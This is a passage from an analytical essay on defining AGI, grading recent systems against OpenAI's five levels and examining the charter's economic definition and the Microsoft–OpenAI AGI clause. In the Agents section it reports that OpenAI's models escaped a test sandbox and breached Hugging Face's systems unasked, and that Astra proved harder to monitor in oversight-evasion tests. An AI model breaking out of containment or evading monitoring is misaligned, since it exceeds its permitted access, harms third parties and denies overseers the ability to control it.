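Even if OpenAI did all of this and everyone agreed that its newest system was at Level 4, nobody could tell how close that was to AGI without agreement on where AGI begins. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age in September 2026 that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general" in its name. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans, the usual standard of comparison, are truly general, and calls AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. If people are specialists too, a machine could match them without being general.

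In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI had already begun. They compared the best chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for many different jobs. They argued that chatbots were general in a similar way, because a user could describe a task the designers had never thought of and the model would often do it competently. They admitted that chatbots invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. But they thought that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which was "a whole other project."

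They also gave a reason to be suspicious of thresholds, based on work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. An arithmetic test might have five-digit answers and give credit only when all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, with independent errors, will answer about 3% of the problems correctly (one half to the fifth power). At 80% per digit it will answer 33% correctly, and at 95% it will answer 77%. The score rises sharply even though accuracy per digit improves gradually. Stages are also all-or-nothing, so a company may announce a new one after only a small improvement.

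Critics rejected the essay almost immediately, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Hanna and Bender devoted a podcast episode to it, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), and called the claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts." A similar exchange took place in 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good benchmark results, even across many tasks, are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. The models had improved a great deal between the two exchanges, but the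 disagreement remained, much as Aguilera Briones would predict.

Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when Musser reported on the dispute in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate, as DeepMind's grid does. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He suggests that language is special because a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. People who lose their language after brain damage may still be able to play chess or do math, but he thinks language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models.

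Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." He and other early AGI researchers expected machines to reach it and keep going, but he doesn't think current systems have the kind of intelligence those researchers wanted to build. Astra helped him get more done, but he said it did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark. Three years earlier, in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) had traced many weaknesses of language models to their basic design. He concluded that gradually improving them was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI with the computing power developers could realistically get, though the models might form a large part of some other design. This is consistent with calling the human level arbitrary, because a design can still fall short of an arbitrary level.

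Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, judges systems by how efficiently they learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. He said it would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. A machine that learned exactly as well as a person would not meet this standard.

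AGI Society notes that on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's human baseline. This seems to count against Bach, but he was complaining about everything that went into training the model beforehand, and the number of actions measures only efficiency during the test.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use "general" to mean a wide range of tasks, Goertzel wants originality and the ability to handle problems the system wasn't prepared for, and Bach wants efficient learning. OpenAI could plausibly assign Level 5 to an AI system that runs a shipping company by itself after training on the records of every shipping company in the world. Agüera y Arcas would presumably say that AGI had already arrived at Level 1 and that the later levels only showed how skilled a general system had become. Goertzel might ask how the system handled a crisis unlike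 anything in the records, and he would probably care more about a Level 4 system, if its inventions were really original. For Bach, even Level 5 might mean little, because a company with enough data and computers could reach it without making its systems learn more efficiently. He might see more promise in a small Level 1 system that knew very little but could learn almost anything from a few books.

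### Distance without a boundary

People who disagree about where AGI begins can still agree that some systems are further from it than others. Nobody can name the minute when night begins, but 3 p.m. is clearly further from it than 8 p.m. A pocket calculator is further from AGI than Astra is, whether the standard is range, originality or learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves recommended thinking of general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no question, and a scorecard can show improvement even if people never agree on a passing score.

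Talk of progress toward AGI can be meaningful without a definite line marking its arrival, but progress is hard to compare when systems differ in more than one way. Suppose System A can do 80 out of 100 tasks after training on a trillion words, while System B can do 50 after training on a billion. A has the wider range, but B may be the more efficient learner, so people who define AGI differently will disagree about which is nearer to it. They would agree only if one system were at least as good in every respect and better in some.

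OpenAI's levels put reasoning, independent action and invention in a single order, which in effect ranks them against one another. A model that produces brilliant ideas but can't work alone for an afternoon would look like an Innovator, while one that works reliably for a week but never produces an original idea would look like an Agent. The first would therefore rank one level higher. The published accounts of the levels don't explain why invention should rank above reliable independent work.

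## Where current systems fall on OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI ranked invention above independent work in July 2024, when it said it was still at Level 1. By late 2026, AI systems had done enough of both for outsiders to test the ranking by grading those systems.

A system's level depends on how strict the grader is. A lenient grader would use the short labels in OpenAI's document and give credit for the best demonstration so far. A strict grader would use the fuller descriptions in Bloomberg's article and require an ability to be dependable, extend beyond one field, and hold up when outsiders check it. Both would agree that current systems have reached Level 1, since chatbots that converse with people already existed when OpenAI wrote the levels.

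### Reasoners

Altman said in 2024 that o1 had clearly reached Level 2, which means solving basic problems as well as a person who has a doctorate but no tools. The lenient grader would have agreed, but the strict grader could have objected that the preview version scored poorly on the SciCode benchmark.

That objection is much weaker now. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results on long-standing problems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had set records on several tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics. The criterion covers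 only "basic" problems, and most people with doctorates will never settle a famous conjecture.

The condition about tools makes the level even easier to reach. Bloomberg's wording rules out tools for the person but not for the system, so a model with algebra software could be compared with someone working by hand. The strict grader can still object that existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with people, as Burnell and colleagues did, but withholding Level 2 for that reason alone would be odd. The two graders now mostly disagree about when systems reached Level 2.

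### Agents

Level 3 has a more definite criterion because it requires a system to spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. Its short label mentions only taking actions, which Astra does. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Axios cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra could do such advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors.

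Some systems have also worked for days. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that an unreleased model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalizing and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, bringing the total to more than four days.

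But running time doesn't show how much useful work a system can do. A model can run for days and achieve nothing, or finish in an hour what would take a person a week. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people. Mistakes in math problems are also unusually easy to undo. A model can try a hundred bad arguments and one good one, then discard the bad ones, whereas an agent that pays the wrong supplier may not get the money back.

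Errors also add up over several days. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting through any given hour without a serious uncorrected mistake, and each hour is independent. It would complete a 72-hour job a little less than half the time. At 99.9% per hour, it would succeed about 93% of the time. The difference between these agents would be hard to see in a short demonstration.

An agent must also act "on a user's behalf." In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This took considerable skill at acting independently, but nobody had asked for it. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had taken care to teach Astra to stay within the user's intent. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests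 of whether it could evade oversight. The strict grader would accept that agents can act for days but would want much better evidence that they can do so reliably for a user.

### Innovators in mathematics

The short label for Level 4 only requires a system to "aid in invention," and many mathematicians evidently think AI does. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of new math preprints (papers released before peer review) in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%. Bloomberg's description requires the system to come up with innovations itself, which is harder to establish.

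Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, designed a test that bears directly on this. Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and AI companies like to announce that their models have solved some. These problems range from ones that generations of experts have failed to solve to ones that were easy once someone made a modest effort. Epoch AI therefore asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalog of Erdős problems, to pick unsolved ones that were important and difficult. He chose 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he required that a solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

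Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours. It had mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. To succeed, it had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems, in 15 and 16 hours, while four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra solved three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts, which don't count toward its score but show how much luck was involved. It solved one of the five problems on all six attempts and another on all four, but solved the other three on only two of four, one of three and one of three. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000.

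The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model that finds a correct argument but can't write it in Lean gets no credit. Writing an argument in Lean can add a lot of work. The original unit-distance disproof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, far more than anyone could quickly check. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed them to an unreleased internal model. The manuscripts solved many of the problems on Bloom's list at once. By the end of October, 17 of the 68 had been solved.

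In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the claims four days after the release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That is about 230 full solutions, or 6% of all the problems the model tried. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000.

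Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about the ten results from August. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, but leaves out "infinitely many" when writing the statement in Lean. Lean would then accept 3 and 5 as a proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the problems.

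Some errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspected that people would find more errors. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but they came too early to give a good estimate of the final error rate. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

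Even when a proof is correct, it can be unclear who deserves credit for it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it released the prompts for only ten of the results. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, but how much the model contributed depends on how much of the result was already in that work.

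The strict grader should still give Astra and its unreleased successor some credit at Level 4. Astra's solutions in Epoch AI's test passed an outside organization's check, and Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty. The grader would add that all of this work is in mathematics and that people chose the questions.

### Innovators in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its model had made a discovery after choosing what to investigate. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists." CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool, so a similar system could be valuable.

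The search was for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting, the biologists asked Claude to look through a huge database for "interesting new examples." Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report for people to review. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts show Claude recognizing the pattern by reading the DNA sequences directly. A conventional search program might have missed it, because such programs look only for features that someone has specified in advance.

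Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He said information about his research might have reached the model through its training, but he thought it more plausible that the search had involved much more human direction and prior knowledge than Anthropic's word "autonomous" suggests.

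If the information leaked, Claude may have recalled the discovery rather than made it. If people guided the search closely, Claude mainly sped up the work of excellent biologists. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Or Claude may have found the pattern independently, since separate research groups often reach the same result. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the training data and the agents' instructions.

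The finding's importance is also uncertain. Anthropic's researchers had not worked out what the viral sequences do, and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary, with no demonstration of gene editing.

A second project, announced in November, went further in the laboratory. Vaults are hollow protein structures in animal and plant cells, and nobody knows what they are for. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and helped choose 44 genes to test. Researchers put the genes into bacteria, and seven produced vault-like structures. Mestre again found the overlap with his own work suspicious, and Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined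 the project as an adviser, found the result exciting but said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's enormous financial resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026).

The biology work is closer to what most people mean by innovation, because Claude had to judge what was interesting. Gustavo Sudre, an AI researcher at King's College London, called that "a real shift" from asking a model to analyze a particular dataset. But the mathematical work is much better evidence, since a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it.

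### Organizations

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried something close to a Level 5 test in November 2026 and described it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month.

Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service called Prebid Brief, which would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before cities asked for bids. It produced the first issues by reading public agendas from 201 local governments, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. Then it began scheduling the work and asked whether it could send public-records requests. Mollick told it to make a demonstration instead, because he worried that the business would take people's money without giving them something good in return.

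Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan at the end of a semester. Fable estimated the plan's chance of success at 20% to 40%. But some systems the business needed weren't in place, and Mollick didn't know how the model would handle sales and marketing. He concluded that if AGI means consistently running a business independently, "we are likely not there yet." The test shows that Fable can plan a business, but he stopped it too early to show whether Fable can run one.

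Fable also did whole projects that might have taken a small team. It wrote a paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Mollick spent less than an hour on it and thought the first draft was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also failed to preregister the study (publicly commit to its methods in advance), though Mollick had asked it to. No human had fully checked the results. Even the lenient grader should withhold Level 5, because an organization has to keep working after the plan or the first draft is finished.

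### The grades and the order of events

| Level | Best evidence that a system meets it | Best evidence that none does | Lenient grade | Strict grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | ChatGPT and its successors | None | Met | Met |
| 2, Reasoners | New mathematical results and Astra's science scores | Few robust comparisons with people who have doctorates | Met in 2024 | Probably met by 2026 |
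| 3, Agents | Astra's office tasks and the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run | Little sign of dependable work for a user over several days; the Hugging Face breach | Met | Not shown |
| 4, Innovators | Astra's verified Erdős solutions and OpenAI's October manuscripts | People chose the math problems, and Claude's part in the enzyme discovery is in dispute | Met | Partly met, in mathematics |
| 5, Organizations | Fable's business plan and research paper | Mollick stopped before Fable ran the business | Not met | Not met |

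The strict grader gives partial credit for Level 4 but finds that nobody has demonstrated Level 3. The Effective Altruism Forum author imagined this possibility in 2024. It happened because mathematical discovery turned out not to require days of independent action. OpenAI's unreleased model needed only about three hours of computing for a typical result. If each level required all the ones below it, the strict grader would have to leave that model at Level 2, alongside systems that have never discovered anything, while the lenient grader would put it at Level 4.

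The cause is jaggedness, meaning that a system can exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. According to Epoch AI, Astra leads on math benchmarks but not on software engineering. Anyone grading a system has to decide whether to go by its best abilities or its worst, and OpenAI's levels include no rule for this.

Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI," a phrase he was already using in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be trusted. Models improved a great deal over the next year and a half, and although Mollick still uses the label, he says the problem is no longer simple errors or invented facts. When he asked Fable to turn a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by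 the poet W. H. Auden into a fun website, its first version was accurate but joyless. Fable fixed this within minutes of his complaint but had not noticed the problem itself, as someone running an organization would need to.

Jaggedness also makes it hard to say whether the levels arrived in order. On the strict reading, they did not. The most lenient reading also puts them out of order if ChatGPT was already an Innovator in some ways, as Toubia thought, because Level 4 then arrived before Level 2. The levels arrived in order only if a grader accepts much less than several days of dependable work from agents but requires real discoveries from innovators.

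A defender of the levels could reply that this is too fussy. Anyone who treated the levels as a rough forecast in July 2024 would have expected AI to reason better first, then act more independently, then make original discoveries, and finally do the work of whole organizations. That is a fair description of the next two years. Level 1 had already been reached, and the other four could have come in 24 orders, so OpenAI did much better than a random guess probably would have. It also did better than the skeptics who expected language models to stall before reaching human-level reasoning.

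The reply is right, but OpenAI was partly forecasting its own work. Axios's article on the levels also described Strawberry, a project Reuters had reported on, in which OpenAI was already trying to build AI that could reason, plan ahead and carry out "deep research" independently. OpenAI could also hardly have put organizations anywhere but last, since they need most of the other abilities. The levels were useful to someone who wondered what OpenAI would try next, but they didn't indicate that a model would settle difficult Erdős problems before a business professor was willing to let one run a small information service.

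## Whether "most economically valuable work" gives AGI a testable threshold

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so the order in which it gains abilities doesn't matter. A system could meet the definition whether it learned to invent things before or after it learned to work alone.

Like DeepMind's levels, the definition has the advantage of concerning results rather than inner workings. It also describes a change that would matter to people with no interest in AI. If machines did most paid work better than people, governments would have to rethink taxes, schools and pensions, whether or not philosophers considered the machines intelligent. The definition is also demanding, because a system can't meet it with good conversation or a record score on a math test.

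The charter's definition has also kept the same wording since at least March 2019, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), whereas OpenAI's five levels had two wordings within a week.

The definition is clear at the extremes. On any reading, a pocket calculator fails, and a system that did every paid job better, faster and more cheaply than the best person would pass. But a threshold is most useful for the systems in between, and whether they pass depends on choices the charter leaves open.

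### What each phrase leaves open

Aguilera Briones describes these choices as hidden parameters. Whether a system counts as AGI depends largely on which people the definition refers to, which tasks it covers, and what help those people get, even if the definition looks like a plain description.

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much help a system may have. Suppose an AI drafts contracts that would each take a lawyer five hours, and the lawyer then spends ten minutes checking each one. The AI saves about 97% of the lawyer's time, but clients may refuse to sign anything the lawyer hasn't checked. A strict reader would say the AI isn't autonomous, while a lenient one would say it is, since junior lawyers have their work checked too.

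"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed, cost or reliability. An AI bookkeeper might make fewer mistakes than a person over the year but once send a client's savings to a stranger, and many clients would care more about that one mistake than about the average. Cost matters too, since nobody would pay an AI $4,000 to do a $400 job slightly better. A test must also settle whether a tie counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human," which lets a system pass by matching human performance.

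"Humans" might mean average adults, average workers in the occupation, or the best ones. Average adults can't perform surgery, so an AI could outperform them at it even if most of its patients died. Surgeons are a more sensible comparison, but then someone has to decide what equipment the surgeons may use. OpenAI has also defined AGI as "generally smarter than humans," and Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, asked which humans that meant and what tools and memory the systems could use, according to Information Age.

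Whether the human can use tools matters more now that many people use AI at work. An AI may fairly easily outperform an accountant working alone. But if the accountant uses the same AI, the AI will fail to outperform them as long as they add anything useful. Improving the AI doesn't make this second test easier, because the accountant gets the improvements too.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but people could count tasks, hours, jobs or wages. A town's workforce might be ten cashiers who earn $30,000 each and one surgeon who earns $400,000. An AI that outperforms only the cashiers would meet the threshold if we count jobs (ten of eleven, or 91%) but not if we count wages ($300,000 of $700,000, or 43%).

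Counting tasks can give a different result from counting jobs. An AI might be better at 18 of the 20 tasks in an accountant's job, while the client still needs an accountant for the other two. The AI would then be better at 90% of the tasks but replace none of the jobs, and if the remaining two tasks take half the accountant's week, it would cover only 50% of the hours. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that put the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers at 2047, and the median date for full automation of labor at 2116. These forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and may be outdated, but the 69-year gap suggests that the wording matters a great deal.

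"Economically valuable work" does not specify an economy or a year. Farming is a much larger part of work in some countries than in others, and people now do jobs that barely existed when OpenAI wrote the charter in 2018. The phrase is also unclear about whether all work that someone would pay for counts equally or better-paid work counts for more.

Finally, the definition doesn't specify whether a system has to do the work or only be able to. Morris and colleagues thought ability was enough, but ability is harder to observe than employment. Employment is an imperfect measure too, because an employer may replace people with a cheaper AI that does the job worse.

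The definition leaves at least eight choices open: how independent the system must be, what counts as better, which people to compare it with, what tools they get, what to count, which place and time to use, whether economic value determines which work counts or how much it counts, and whether the system must do the work or only be able to. Even with only two options for each choice, there would be 256 versions of the definition. Many would give the same result for any given system, but a company that wanted a particular result would have many versions to choose from.

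### When most work is physical

Whether to include physical work is a ninth choice, and it can decide the result by itself. Suppose a country's workers earn 60% of their wages from physical work and 40% from computer work. An AI outperforms them at 90% of the computer work, measured by wages, and at none of the physical work. If only computer work counts, the AI scores 90% and qualifies as AGI, but if all paid work counts, it scores 36%, well short of half.

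In this country, better software for computer work could not change the second result, because even a perfect system would reach only 40%. To pass, the AI would also have to outperform people at more than 14 units of physical work, or nearly a quarter of it.

The same AI could pass the threshold in another country without improving. If it is better than people at 90% of computer work, it passes where computer work makes up more than about 56% of wages (50 divided by 0.9). Moving factories abroad could therefore bring an AI closer to the threshold, because computer work would make up a larger share of the wages left in the country.

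The charter doesn't mention cognitive work, so a literal reader would include physical jobs. Fortune's paraphrase and Morris and colleagues' own definition of AGI both leave them out. That makes sense for someone who wants to know about intelligence, since a person can be brilliant without being able to do physical work, but less sense for someone who chose the charter definition because it tracks what happens to society. A country where people still do 60% of the paid work is very different from one where they do almost none.

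When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested in September 2026 that the "AGI era" had begun, he stressed that Astra could control a user's computer, fill out forms and work through spreadsheets faster than people. In the imaginary country, this would be evidence about the 40 units of computer work, but almost none about the other 60.

### When success makes work cheap

Suppose we include all work and measure its value by wages, and an AI meets the definition because it outperforms people at work worth 60 out of 100. Then several companies offer equally good systems, and competition cuts the price of that work by 90%. If people buy the same amount of it as before, it is now worth 6, while the rest is still worth 40. The AI's share has fallen to 6 out of 46, or 13%, so it no longer meets the definition.

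Economic value depends on what buyers want and what else they can get, so the value of an AI's work can fall without the AI becoming any worse. The newsletter Notes from the Circus makes the same point about people, noting that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates.

The result would change if people bought more of the work once it became cheap, as they did with long-distance phone calls. The table varies only how much of the AI's work people buy, and keeps the 90% price cut and the 40 units of other work the same.

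| Amount of the AI's work people buy | Value of that work | Total value | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 | 46 | 13% |
| 3 times as much | 18 | 58 | 31% |
| 7 times as much | 42 | 82 | 51% |
| 10 times as much | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 20 times as much | 120 | 160 | 75% |

Demand has to grow almost sevenfold for the AI to stay above half. That might happen with software, because people could probably use far more of it than they buy now. It is much less likely with tax returns, because most people need only one a year, however cheap it is.

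People might also spend the money they save on work that AI can't do. If they spent all 54 units this way and only raised the price of that work, it would be worth 94 units and AI's share would drop to 6%.

An AI could cross the threshold more than once. Suppose its share has fallen to 13%, and it then learns to outperform people at half of the remaining work, worth 20 units. Its share rises to 26 out of 46 units, or 57%, and it passes again. If competition then cuts the price of the newly learned work by 90% too, its share drops to 8 out of 28, or 29%, and it fails again, even though it outperforms people at much more work than it did at the start.

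The problem goes away if economic value is used only to decide which work to include, because cheap work still qualifies as long as someone will pay for it. But then people have to measure "most" by something other than money, so they again have to choose between tasks, hours and jobs.

### Work that nobody pays for

Johnson objects to making economic value the standard. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions, regulation and "what societies choose to reward." In the country with 60 units of physical work, suppose that 20 of those units go to nurses and other care workers, and the government doubles their pay. Total wages rise from 100 to 120, so the 36 units of work that the AI was better at fall from 36% of the total to 30%, even though neither the AI nor the nursing has changed.

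She also says that the definition favors productivity over ethical judgment, care, responsibility, democratic reasoning and social knowledge. This is only partly right, because many people are paid for work that requires these things. An AI can't outperform nurses without caring for patients, or judges without exercising judgment. But the definition ignores care that people give for free. If two neighbors who look after their own children started paying each other to do it instead, the same childcare would count as economically valuable work, and an AI that can't look after children would be further from meeting the definition.

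A defender could answer that OpenAI wanted a definition that reflects the economy, so it has to reflect what the economy rewards. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know what will happen to jobs, but it doesn't address Johnson's further question of why economic value should decide whether an intelligence is general. A machine might learn any subject faster than any person and still fall short of the charter definition because it couldn't do manual work.

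### The definition in a contract

For years, a great deal of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license it only "pre-AGI technologies." TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the companies' contract, made public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work."

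This is the charter definition with "systems" changed to "a system." The change could matter because a reader of the charter might count the combined work of many narrow programs, such as one that translates and one that reads X-rays, whereas the contract apparently required a single system to do all the work.

OpenAI described AGI differently when it announced the partnership, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A system that had mastered six sciences but couldn't do routine office work, such as payroll, might meet that description without meeting the contract's definition.

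OpenAI's board alone decided whether the company had achieved AGI, so its members (six, according to VentureBeat) could end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had. According to Fortune, Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early.

In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, the companies added a profit test. The Decoder reports that this "Sufficient AGI" clause would end Microsoft's exclusive rights if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. In December 2024, The Information put that total at about $100 billion, most of it for Microsoft, citing documents that OpenAI had given investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) found the $92 billion target in planning documents from early 2023. The target was roughly seven times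 the $13 billion or so that Microsoft had invested by then.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the $100 billion figure as an addition to the "most economically valuable work" requirement, though people often describe the figure as OpenAI and Microsoft's definition of AGI.

The clause only required the AI to be capable of generating the profits, so an accountant couldn't have determined whether it met the requirement. The board would have had to forecast what customers would pay, how many there would be and what competitors would charge. Microsoft had the right to approve the method, presumably because different methods could produce very different forecasts. If three companies had equally good systems and undercut one another, perhaps none could earn $100 billion, even if each system could do most of the world's work.

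On October 28, 2025, the companies gave the final decision to an independent panel of experts. OpenAI (2025) listed several things that depended on the panel or on the arrival of AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
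- Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service would be the only one to offer OpenAI's models to developers through an API (a connection for other software), until AGI.

However, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The companies had therefore already protected one of Microsoft's most important rights from any dispute over the definition of AGI.

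The independent panel solved the problem of OpenAI judging itself, but it didn't make the threshold clearer to outsiders. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not revealed who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use, or what they meant by AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, showed that they didn't share a definition or a timeline. The panel could have chosen any of the versions described above, and the public would not have known which one before the verdict, and perhaps not after it.

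In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, on April 27, they announced new terms. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) list the same ones on their websites:

- OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress."
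- Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.

None of the published terms mentions AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, "as far as I can tell," and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the terms the same way. They are very likely right about the payments, but neither company explicitly said that it had abolished the panel. The announcement also doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the panel's verdict could have ended early. Unless the companies have changed the terms since April, the payments and the license now end on fixed dates, which a new model can't bring forward.

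OpenAI and Microsoft tried the charter's wording, a profit test and a panel before settling on fixed dates, 2030 and 2032. They had lawyers, access to unreleased models and a strong financial reason to agree on what AGI meant, so their switch to dates is some evidence that the definition is hard to use in a contract. It doesn't prove that the definition can't work in one, because the companies said they wanted greater predictability, and both got other things from the new deal, such as OpenAI's freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors.

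### What a repair would cost

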